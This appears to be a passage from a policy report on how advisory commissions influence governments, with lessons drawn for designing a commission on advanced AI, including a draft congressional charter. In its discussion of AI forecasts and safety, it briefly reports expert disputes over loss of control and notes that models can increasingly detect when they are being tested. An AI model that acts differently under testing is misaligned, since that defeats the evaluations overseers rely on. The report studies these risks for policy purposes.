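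*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), which reviews Tama's book, describes two ways he measured a commission's impact. He checked whether the government adopted the commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also asked commission participants and government officials to rate its impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). He interviewed 209 people in all. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had the highest rating, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33. The median was 2.95.

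Tama's statistical tests, which controlled for other variables, supported the predictions that commissions have more impact if they follow a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress creates them, and if they have a narrow mandate. *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports his figures. On average, panels that the executive branch created after a crisis had about half their recommendations implemented, compared with around 31 per cent for panels without a crisis.

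Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. Such an event makes existing policy unpopular, but politicians may still disagree about what to do. A unanimous report from respected people in both parties gives them a proposal they can agree on. He thinks a commission's political credibility usually matters more than its technical expertise.

His best example is a commission that George W. Bush set up in 2004 to protect himself politically, because investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and he was about to seek re-election. One of its proposals was to combine the intelligence and counterterrorism divisions of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI's director objected, but Bush ordered the change. A senior FBI official later agreed that the bureau had opposed it and that the commission's report had prompted Bush to act. This is unusually good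 evidence of influence because it comes from the agency that opposed the change.

Presidential panels did better than congressional ones partly because presidents can appoint them faster and their members tend to be less divided by party. This helps them agree and report while politicians are still under pressure. At the other extreme, the congressional bioethics committee of the 1980s never reported. But Congress created the commission on the 2001 attacks, which scored highest in Tama's study, and gave it a broad mandate, so neither feature rules out success.

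Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, adds that more than two-thirds of the 51 commissions he studied, or at least 35, issued unanimous reports. Unanimity can't be enough for influence. At most 25 commissions can have scored above the median for influence, so at least ten unanimous ones scored no better than the median.

The ratings are the weakest part of the study. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, points out that some commissions had as few as two raters, and the median was six. A panel on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government had adopted none of its main proposals after a year and a half. A panel on intelligence that Johnson had worked for scored only 2.78, and he thought it had achieved more. Tama replied that officials know about changes that outsiders cannot see. This is true, but some raters had taken part in the commissions they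 rated.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a more recent body, did well without the features Tama recommends. Congress created it to devise a strategy for cyber defence, with a broad mandate and no particular crisis behind it. According to FDD, which runs the project that continues the commission's work, the government had at least partly implemented 58 per cent of its 82 recommendations within two years. Tama's 31 per cent counts only full adoption, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the commission had other advantages. Few politicians had fixed opinions on the subject, its staff turned 54 recommendations into draft legislation, and some of its members sat on the committees that could pass it.

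### From security to moral questions

Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, concedes that his findings may not fully apply to other commissions because he studied only security panels. He expects a crisis to help commissions on domestic subjects too, but notes that reorganising a security agency provokes less opposition than changing taxes or pensions because it rarely affects most people directly. Moral disputes can provoke at least as much opposition as changes to taxes or pensions.

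A crisis and a presidential appointment may not be enough to make a commission influential. President Johnson created the Kerner Commission after the Detroit riots of 1967, and the commission concluded that white institutions had created and maintained the ghetto. Its report sold more than two million copies, but Tama found that it led to no significant changes in policy.

After a terrorist attack, almost everyone agrees that the government should prevent another. Some events produce similar agreement on a moral question, as the Alabama syphilis study did. But the first IVF baby and Dolly the cloned sheep were scientific advances, and people disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong. Of the commissions in the table, only the National Commission and the German energy commission clearly followed a crisis in Tama's sense. Both got quick results, as he would predict, at least on their most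 urgent subject.

His two-year limit would also exclude much of the influence in the table. Canada's commission, the Warnock Committee and the EU's expert group would count as failures, because no law based on their main proposals passed within two years.

The advantage of presidential panels carries over even less well. A president can order the FBI to reorganise but could not lift Congress's ban on funding research that destroyed embryos. Clinton's and Bush's bioethics panels could therefore persuade the president who appointed them and still get no legislation. The difference matters less in Britain or Germany, where the government usually has a majority in parliament.

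### Studies of other commissions

According to Tama, Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 American commissions found that the president or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This test is more generous than counting every recommendation, because a commission passes if even one important recommendation is acted on.

Inwood and Johns's *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* collects studies of ten Canadian inquiries, on subjects as different as a northern pipeline, the blood supply and new reproductive technologies. The Mowat Centre (2016), a Canadian policy institute, reported that the outcomes ranged from "transformative and direct" to "marginal and limited", and saw no simple relationship between inquiries and policy change. It also warned that a government may set up an inquiry because support for change is already growing.

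Australian studies of whether governments implemented recommendations have produced less consistent results. Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six federal royal commissions and interviewed stakeholders in each. They concluded that governments had not extensively implemented the recommendations of this century's royal commissions, partly because of hostile conditions in the public sector. The Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Royal Commission releases implementation report* gives a better record for 67 earlier inquiries on related subjects. Governments had implemented 48 per cent of those inquiries' 288 recommendations in full and 16 per cent in part. The two studies looked at different inquiries, so both may be right.

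### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Famous commissions are over-represented in the table. Congress alone has created more than 160 commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service, though some only organised anniversary commemorations. Stark and Yates observe in *Public Inquiries and Policy Design* that scholars often come across an inquiry in their own field, write about it once and move on. The table is therefore likely to omit forgotten reports and dull ones that quietly succeeded. It nearly omitted one such success, the President's Commission's proposal for common research rules.

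Researchers may also choose cases because they succeeded. Mintrom (2022) examined three Australian royal commissions that had led to major policy change and identified strategies they shared. Without ignored commissions for comparison, readers cannot tell whether the failures used the same strategies. Kennedy included failures, but he chose both the successes and the failures by reputation.

*Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert panels to manage blame, but avoid them when delegating to experts looks too risky. If other governments do the same, they appoint crisis commissions mainly when they find the likely advice acceptable, which would make those commissions look more persuasive than they are.

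Even in a perfect list of cases, the features would occur together. After Fukushima, for example, the German energy commission had a narrow question, a short deadline, a pending decision and a willing chancellor. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in sixteen ways, but the table has only fourteen rows. Several combinations never occur in it, so nobody can use these cases to separate the features' effects.

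A commission can answer a narrow question quickly and still not lead to a law. Clinton's commission on cloning was given a narrow question after a sudden event and answered in little more than three months, but Congress passed no law. The German energy commission, also given a narrow question after a sudden event, finished in eight weeks, and a law followed in a month. Comparing it only with Canada's Royal Commission, which had a huge mandate, took four years and waited another ten for a law, suggests that governments should ask narrow questions and demand quick answers. A more likely explanation for the different outcomes in Germany and the United States is that most of the Bundestag already wanted to leave nuclear power, while Congress was divided over whether a cloning ban should cover embryos for research.

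## How commissions handled disagreement among experts

President Clinton's bioethics commission reached agreement on human cloning partly by setting aside the question of cloned embryos, which then divided Congress. A commission that reaches agreement this way may only pass the dispute on to the people who read its report. How far it can avoid this depends on what its members disagree about.

### Facts, forecasts and values

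Better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts. Canada's Royal Commission thought there was good evidence for IVF only in women with blocked fallopian tubes, while clinics that offered it more widely evidently disagreed. A clinical trial could show whether IVF works for those other patients.

When experts disagree about a forecast, a government's decision can prevent the events that would show who was right. In 1988 the dissenters on the American fetal tissue panel predicted that funding transplants would lead to more abortions. The health secretary accepted their argument and refused the funding, so for years nobody could test the prediction.

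Evidence and time may not settle a disagreement about values. The members of the Warnock Committee all attended the same seminar on how embryos grow but still split thirteen to three on whether to allow research on them.

Most disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Germans who argued about nuclear power disagreed about how likely a disaster was, but also about whether anyone may weigh such a disaster against cheap electricity. People also use one kind of argument in place of the other. Someone who thinks embryo research is wrong in itself may argue instead that it will lead to designer babies, because that prospect can frighten people who don't share their beliefs about embryos. If a commission refutes the prediction, that person will still think the research is wrong.

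### Ways of dealing with a split

Commission members can agree on a rule for different reasons, as the members of Germany's energy commission did in 2011. They can then write a text that a legislature can enact without any of them giving up a principle. But they may not agree on how to change the rule when circumstances change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, someone who compared the risks of different energy sources could argue for running the last reactors longer, but someone who rejected nuclear power outright could not. The 2011 agreement contained no basis for choosing between these positions.

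If the members can't agree on a rule either, the majority can write the report and the others can sign dissents. Canada's commission printed more than 90 pages of dissent by Suzanne Rozell Scorsone. Publishing dissents lets the majority make definite proposals without weakening them to win the last few signatures, and lets readers see who disagreed and why. It also gives opponents a respectable argument to quote, as when the health secretary quoted the fetal tissue panel's dissenters.

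A report can also set out rival options without choosing between them. British ministers did something similar in their 1989 bill, which contained one clause allowing embryo research and another banning it. This approach treats both sides fairly and suits a question that elected politicians ought to decide. But if a commission makes no recommendation, its supporters have no specific policy to press for. Whoever drafts the options also has a good deal of power, because readers may not notice that one is missing.

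Vague wording lets every member sign, but it also made the New York task force's advice easy for the mayor to satisfy. Vague wording can still help by keeping a disputed subject in the document. The EU's expert group changed its "red lines" to "critical concerns", and legislators later banned some of the practices in question. But a reader of the guidelines could not tell that some members had wanted prohibitions.

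The quickest way for a commission to handle disagreement is to leave out likely dissenters. Germany's energy commission included no reactor operators or anti-nuclear campaigners, and it finished in eight weeks. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that others would agree, and the people left out can still fight the proposals later. No AI company had an author in California's working group, but the companies bargained with legislators afterwards, and the compulsory audits were dropped from the bill.

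Signed dissents and rival options seem best suited to disagreements about values, because they show politicians a choice that experts cannot make for them. When experts disagree about facts, investigating the question is better than recording the disagreement. Vague wording is worst for forecasts, since nobody can later check whether a vague prediction came true.

### Do divided councils leave politicians freer?

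Bogner and Menz, two sociologists, argued in 2007 that politicians can benefit when an ethics council disagrees. They briefly compared how politicians in Germany and Austria referred to ethics councils when defending decisions on subjects such as stem cells. They considered it almost impossible to measure the councils' real impact and did not try to.

Disagreements over interests are easier to settle by compromise than disagreements over values. Employers and trade unions on a commission about labour-market reform can each give something up, but a Catholic theologian on an ethics commission can't bargain over the moral status of the embryo. Governments know this and still appoint people who oppose their views, because an ethics council without them would lack credibility. By contrast, a conservative government would be unlikely to ask a Marxist economist for advice on economic policy.

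In the main example, a grant application by the brain researcher Oliver Brüstle set off a German debate about embryonic stem cells in 2001. Two advisory bodies, both internally divided, reported shortly before the Bundestag's main debate. Most members of the National Ethics Council, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had created, favoured allowing scientists to import the cells, while a majority of the Bundestag's own inquiry commission opposed it.

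On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag voted to allow imports of human embryonic stem cells under narrow conditions, broadly as the majority of the National Ethics Council had recommended. Many members of parliament disliked the council and saw it as the chancellor's tool. They rarely cited it as an authority, which would not have been very convincing because its report also contained the opposite opinion. They argued that because the experts disagreed, elected politicians had to decide. A Free Democrat drew the same conclusion in a 2007 debate on living wills.

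Austria's bioethics commission was also divided. Politicians combined parts of the majority's and the minority's opinions into what Bogner and Menz call a *Bastelkonsens*, a do-it-yourself consensus. They then said they were simply following the commission, so that they would not appear to have made a decision themselves.

Bogner and Menz conclude that expert dissent on a moral question shows that politicians could have chosen differently, which makes their decision political. In their view, dissent does not weaken the decision and is probably even a sign of good advice on such questions. Hohmann, in *Ethikexpertise in öffentlichen Entscheidungsprozessen*, takes a similar view of what he calls "functional dissent".

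The German case shows that members of parliament felt free to choose, since they voted against the majority of their own inquiry commission. But the more freedom politicians have, the harder it is to credit a commission with influencing their choice. The Bundestag might have reached the same compromise without either body. Bogner and Menz think the councils still helped by defining which positions were plausible, but this is hard to test. Politicians can also do nothing. The President's Council in Washington split ten to seven on cloning for research, and Congress enacted neither side's proposal.

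Officials can also use an ethics body to keep a decision away from public debate. In *Bioethical Expertise and Government*, Preston summarises a study by the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet of the EU's dispute in the early 2000s over funding embryonic stem cell research. When the debate reached a stalemate, the European Commission asked the European Group on Ethics for recommendations, then used the group to control the policy process despite the open conflict. This looks more like the Austrian pattern than the German one, because expert dissent gives politicians the freedom Bogner and Menz describe only if the politicians acknowledge the dissent.

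### The case for unanimity

The more common view is that a report gets its force from unanimity, because a government that rejects it has no commission member on its side. A survey of six congressional commissions, which Wright introduced for the website Just Security, contrasts two commissions of ten members each. Republican and Democratic leaders each chose five members for one of them, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its report was unanimous, and Congress passed most of its recommendations.

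Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to find the causes of the banking crisis. Democratic leaders chose six members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings. In 2011 all six Democratic appointees voted for the final report and all four Republican appointees dissented. One of the four, Peter Wallison, later called the result a "foregone conclusion" and blamed the way Congress had designed the commission.

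The contrast is limited evidence that unanimity gives a commission more influence. Congress had not asked the financial commission for recommendations, and it had already passed its main banking reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, in 2010, so even a unanimous report in 2011 would have come too late. The security commissions Tama studied also show that unanimity alone is not enough.

The party-line vote did more damage to the financial commission's task of explaining what had happened. People expect a Catholic and an atheist to disagree about embryos, but when every member's account of the causes of a crisis matches the party that appointed them, readers have good reason to suspect that politics decided the findings. Agreement across parties therefore matters more for facts than for values. Unanimity also helps when a proposal needs a new law and its opponents would be happy for nothing to change,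 because any printed dissent gives legislators a reason to wait.

### When will AI match human professionals?

Experts on advanced AI disagree about facts, values and, to an unusual degree, forecasts. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the news site Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance in November of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

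Outside panels expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the views of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute asked about two different milestones:

| Who | Milestone | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
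| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Institute's experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at software tasks taking an expert eight hours or more | Median 2028 |
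| Institute's experts | Same | Median 2030 |
| Public | Same | Median 2037 |

The laboratory leaders and the panels differ by about twenty years partly because they used different definitions. A system could match most people at most mental work long before it beat the best tenth of professionals in every office job. A commission that put all these dates on one chart would exaggerate the disagreement. On the software question, where everyone used the same definition, the medians still differ by nine years, and the superforecasters expect the fastest progress.

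Recent results give commissions good reason to take short-term forecasts from AI laboratories seriously, even from people like Hassabis and Legg, whose company sells AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that people would have done well to assume that what these leaders promised in six months would take between six and eighteen. However, 18 months of results are little evidence of whether a forecast for 2047 is right.

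Forecasts vary so widely that the choice of members could decide which one a commission adopts. A panel of academics might plan for advanced AI in the 2040s, and a panel from the AI laboratories might plan for it in 2028. A commission can also leave a minority forecast unexplained. The EU's expert group addressed machines escaping human control in an unsigned footnote, which gave readers no arguments to return to when the technology changed.

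### How the International AI Safety Report presents disagreement

Governments that met at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 started a regular scientific report on advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Contributors don't need to dissent because they don't have to endorse the whole report, which makes it easier for nominees from countries as different as China, India and the United Kingdom to work on the same text.

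Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement in several ways. On the pace of progress they set options side by side, using four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- **Progress stalls.** AI still does quickly what takes people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI works as a useful assistant that can handle a computer and correct some of its own errors.
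- **Progress continues.** AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month, with only general direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and revises its own plans towards broad goals.

They call all four plausible and report little expert consensus on which is most likely.

In a pilot survey by METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI can do, eight AI forecasting experts put the chance that six years of recent AI progress would soon be compressed into two at 20 per cent, while ten superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that they mainly doubted whether AI would become so good at research. Asking for estimates under a stated assumption is a useful way to locate a disagreement, but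 this survey was small.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute over this risk to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use such abilities harmfully, and how people will deploy them. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues cite work on both sides but do not say how many experts hold each view.

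This is much more informative than the EU group's footnote, but it goes out of date quickly. The report covers evidence from before December 2025 and puts the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete 80 per cent of the time at about half an hour. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels a few months later, the figure was already an hour and a half.

A newer United Nations body has been less open about its differences. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio also co-chairs, to document both consensus and disagreement. Its forty members published a preliminary report in July, in which they claimed "broad consensus" but added that no member need endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain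 that the panel smoothed over disputes. They want it to explain how much agreement counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. The complaint seems fair, because readers who know that members disagree, but not where, can't tell which findings to rely on.

### What a commission would still have to decide

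Bengio and colleagues describe the same "evidence dilemma" as California's working group, but leave policymakers to choose between acting early and waiting. A commission that advised on policy would have to say how much evidence is enough to justify acting, and who should bear the risk in the meantime.

Sometimes the disagreement about forecasts won't affect whether a safety measure is worth adopting. Suppose a measure would fully prevent a harm that follows if progress speeds up as in the pilot survey. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of that speed-up multiplied by the harm is greater than the cost. At the experts' 20 per cent, the harm must be more than 5 times the cost, and at the superforecasters' 8 per cent, it must be more than 12.5 times. The two groups therefore need to settle their dispute only if the harm is between 5 and 12.5 times the cost. Above that range both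 should support the measure, and below it both should oppose it.

But choosing a value for *H* is partly a moral decision. Members would have to decide how to count deaths against lost medical benefits, whether people not yet born matter as much as the living, and whether to include a small chance of extinction in the formula. Some would object to the multiplication itself, as opponents of nuclear power did in Germany, and more accurate forecasts would not resolve their objection.

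Members who expect AGI in 2028 and members who expect it in 2050 could still sign the same conditional recommendation, for example that certain controls should begin once AI can complete month-long research projects unaided, even though they would expect this to happen at different times. Somebody would have to measure whether the condition had been met, which is difficult because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Before signing, the members would also have to agree on the controls, including how much benefit people should give up for safety.

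## How to design a commission on advanced AI

In 2026 several people in the United States and Britain called for a commission on questions like these. Neither country seems to have appointed one by the end of the year, but each government had set up a body that does part of what such a commission would do.

### Proposals and bodies in late 2026

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) asks Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months for its first report. Its members would include leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. The commission would consider what the federal government should do, what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, how companies and governments should share information,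 and which international agreements are most urgent.

In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding asked the British government to consider something like the Warnock Committee for advanced AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she complained that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, studies what models do and not what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out a moral framework and then a legal one. She made the same request in another exchange, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Seven months after Warnock's committee reported, most MPs who voted on the subject wanted to ban embryo research, so Harding overstated the committee's effect when she told the Lords that it had settled public opinion.

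President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, but one of them is building a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

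The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up a commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. The commission's twelve members were mostly doctors, health researchers and AI specialists. They published 44 recommendations a year later. One was that hospitals first use a new AI model under close supervision, and that the model get fuller authorisation only after proving safe. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates of learner drivers. The commission also wanted continuous monitoring of devices in use, public information about their safety, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

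| Body | State in December 2026 | Ethics commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Baird's congressional commission | Proposed | Partly. It would only advise, but much of its work would concern how to organise the government |
| Harding's Warnock-style commission | Proposed | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | At work | No. Its leaders are officials who run agencies and can act on their own conclusions |
| UK healthcare commission | Reported in September | Partly. It only advised, but mainly on how to regulate medical devices |

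### Choosing the question and the timetable

A commission should answer one narrow question that a legislature or agency is about to decide anyway. A decision was already pending in all the fastest cases, from the American rules on fetal research to California's disclosure law. This is good evidence that a pending decision leads to a quick result, but weak evidence that the government will adopt the commission's recommendations, because Congress passed no law after President Clinton's commission reported on cloning.

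Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. In the cloning case, almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but members could not agree on what else to ban. People who want AI guardrails may disagree just as much about what they should be, so a commission needs to work on those disagreements.

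Baird's four questions are too broad by this standard. Each could take a commission a year. The National Commission did its worst work on topics that Congress had added to its main subject. The healthcare commission had a better-defined job, because the MHRA planned to publish new rules in 2026 and wanted advice on them.

The commission should also publish interim reports. The best precedent is the American security commission on AI, which sent Congress recommendations in time for the yearly defence bill instead of saving them for its final report. This is only moderate support, because it is a single case and that commission had friendly committees to write to. Baird offers another precedent from the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. The foundation convened a task force on intelligence and terrorism in April 2002, which produced a plan within six months for agencies to share information.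 Agencies began to carry out the plan while the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 was still working, and that commission took up the same ideas over the following 20 months. The example is therefore better evidence that early reports are valuable than that a congressional commission can finish in six months.

### Choosing the members

Members should serve until the commission closes, although the evidence for this is thin. Turnover may have weakened one late report of the President's Commission, but Canada's Royal Commission lost four members and most of its main proposals were still enacted. Still, keeping the same members throughout has almost no downside.

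The case for limiting industry ties is stronger, but it rests on what commissions recommend rather than on whether governments listen. Members' interests seem to affect what a commission is willing to recommend, as when the EU's expert group dropped its "red lines". A commission deciding whether companies may sell their products should therefore exclude people who would profit from its decision.

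Experts without such ties are hard to find. HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025) reported that Google and Microsoft would be represented on the healthcare commission, but the twelve members listed in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* include no employee of either company. One of the twelve, Neil Lawrence, holds a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind and is chief scientist at an AI company. The trade association for medical technology took part in a working group that he chaired. A sensible compromise is to let companies join working groups without a vote on the conclusions, provided the commission publishes who attended.

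### Getting information from companies

A legal power to obtain information should probably take priority over most other design choices. Advice on whether to restrict particular AI models depends on the companies' own test results and incident records, and a company has little reason to volunteer bad ones. That reasoning is strong, but the evidence from past commissions is limited. It comes mainly from New York's task force, which lacked this power and produced a vague report. Britain's data ethics centre also lacked it but made a specific proposal, so a commission doesn't always need it.

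Companies would reasonably want to protect their trade secrets, and some details of dangerous abilities should stay secret. The commission could read records containing either in private and publish a summary of what it relied on. It would still need people who can interpret them. The US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, CAISI, could help, but its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, so a commission should have enough money to hire its own testers.

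### Writing the recommendations

When a proposal needs legislation, the commission should draft the text. This has worked well when legislators were already fairly willing, as with the model law on the definition of death and the security commission's clauses for the defence bill. But a draft can't create a majority, as Clinton found with his bill on cloning.

Members who disagree should publish signed dissents with their reasons. Dissents have little proven effect on whether governments adopt a commission's recommendations, and can even make adoption less likely, because opponents can quote them. They are still worth publishing on AI because a minority may turn out to be right within a few years, and later readers will then need its reasons.

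### After the report

A duty to respond is worth having, but the evidence for it is mixed. The American health department acted quickly on fetal research under such a duty, then ignored other recommendations under the same law. The UK's commission on regulating AI in healthcare got a fast response though no statute required one. The chief executive of the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, promised at the launch that the agency would act on the recommendations (UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*), and the government accepted all 44 of them 26 days after the report (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026)). This is weak evidence that the commission influenced policy, because the MHRA had set it up, supplied its secretariat and already wanted new rules.

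Another British reply shows why a deadline matters for AI. In March 2025, the government accepted all 15 recommendations on AI in medical devices from the Regulatory Horizons Council, an advisory body, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). But the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* notes that generative AI had emerged since the council reported, so ministers were answering advice about an earlier generation of the technology.

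Somebody should keep pressing for action after a commission reports. The security commission kept working for seven months after its final report, and a private institute continues the work of the commission on cyber defence. Both commissions had many proposals adopted, though both also had members close to the committees that passed them. Some reports, such as the *Belmont Report*, stayed in use without a follow-up body because people needed them in their daily work. A follow-up body matters most when a reluctant official has to act on the proposals.

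The healthcare commission's proposals now depend on the MHRA, which is willing to act on them. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that trials of monitoring began immediately, that draft guidance is due in December 2026, and that a consultation on which devices to regulate will follow next year. Carrying out the recommendations will still be harder than accepting them. Stronger enforcement powers will probably need legislation, and ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the habits that develop on hospital wards will decide how people use AI.

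### How AI differs from the earlier subjects

The most obvious difference is that AI develops faster than embryo research did. The Warnock Committee took two years and Parliament took another six, but the science had still not overtaken the 14-day limit when it became law. An AI commission working at that pace would be advising on models that companies had long since replaced. This weakens the lesson that a slow, thorough inquiry can eventually succeed. It also makes it riskier to fix numbers in a statute, so draft legal text should specify who can update them and how often.

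The 14-day limit and Germany's rules for crashes were also easier to accept because nobody could yet break them. AI companies already earn money from the models a commission would want to restrict. A commission can still propose limits on abilities no model has yet, but it may not have long to do so.

Knowledge about advanced AI is also more concentrated than knowledge about embryology was. Anne McLaren could teach the Warnock Committee embryology because scientists had published most of it. A few companies know the most about frontier models, and they choose what to publish. In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron warned of AI in infrastructure "that the state can neither inspect nor exit", according to Parallel Parliament. This concentration of knowledge makes it harder for an AI commission to leave industry out, as Germany's energy commission did. Unless the commission had a legal power to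 obtain information, excluding the companies would leave its members ignorant about the models.

Even a commission with complete access would face unresolved technical questions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A commission on AI would have to choose a limit while the tests were still in dispute, whereas Warnock's members could base theirs on settled biology.

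The third difference is competition between states. Britain gave up little by regulating embryo research on its own, but governments see leadership in AI as a source of military and economic power. Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with keeping America in the lead, and even Baird, who wants regulation, wants to keep that lead. Harding acknowledged the fear that strict rules would drive companies abroad. Competition weakens the lesson that one country can settle a moral dispute with its own law and regulator. The lesson still partly holds, because the EU and California have both passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for others.

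Harms from AI can also cross borders more easily than those from earlier technologies, apart from nuclear power. Criminals in one country can use a model from another to attack computers in a third, whereas an embryo stays in the laboratory. A national commission can propose rules only for developers its own government can reach. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Few governments would object to that in general terms. A commission could help by working out what the principle would require of a company, such as being able to shut a model down, so that negotiators had something specific to agree on.

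### A charter for one question

Suppose Congress wants advice on whether companies should need federal approval before they release a frontier model. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have lapsed. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Legislators are therefore likely to face the question again, with or without a commission.

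The commission would consider whether to require approval for AI models and, if so, which models would need it, who would grant it, on what evidence and within how many days. Its mandate would exclude copyright, jobs and military uses. The four party leaders in the House and Senate would each choose two members, and those eight would choose three more, so neither party would pick a majority. The eleven would elect a chair. Nobody who works for a frontier AI company or has money invested in one could be a member, though all these companies would give evidence.

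| Date | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The charter becomes law. Until Congress votes on the commission's bill, developers must notify the government 30 days before releasing a frontier model | Delay should not give either side everything it wants |
| 31 March 2027 | Party leaders' appointments are due, and work starts once six members are in place | The bioethics committee that Congress created in 1985 did not meet until September 1988 |
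| 1 May 2027 | Developers hand over the test results and incident records that the commission has requested | New York's task force never got a full list of systems |
| 1 September 2027 | Interim report on the facts, the options and anything that cannot wait | This meets Baird's six-month limit, and Congress is usually still negotiating the defence bill |
| 1 December 2027 | Final report with a draft bill and signed dissents | Nine months was enough for California's working group |
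| 30 January 2028 | The Commerce Department answers each recommendation and gives reasons for any refusal | The National Research Act also used a 60-day deadline, but only for publishing recommendations |
| 31 March 2028 | Both chambers vote on the bill | Congress used special fast procedures for closing military bases |
| 1 June 2028 | The commission reports on what the government has done, then closes | The security commission stayed for seven months after its own final report |

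The 30-day notice is the most important part of the charter. If developers could release models freely while the commission worked, opponents of an approval requirement would benefit from every month of delay, as opponents of embryo research did after 1979. Under the notice rule, both companies and people who think notice is not enough have a reason to want a decision. Congress could use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models require notice. That threshold is a crude way to decide which models need approval, but a mistake matters less when developers only have to send a notice.

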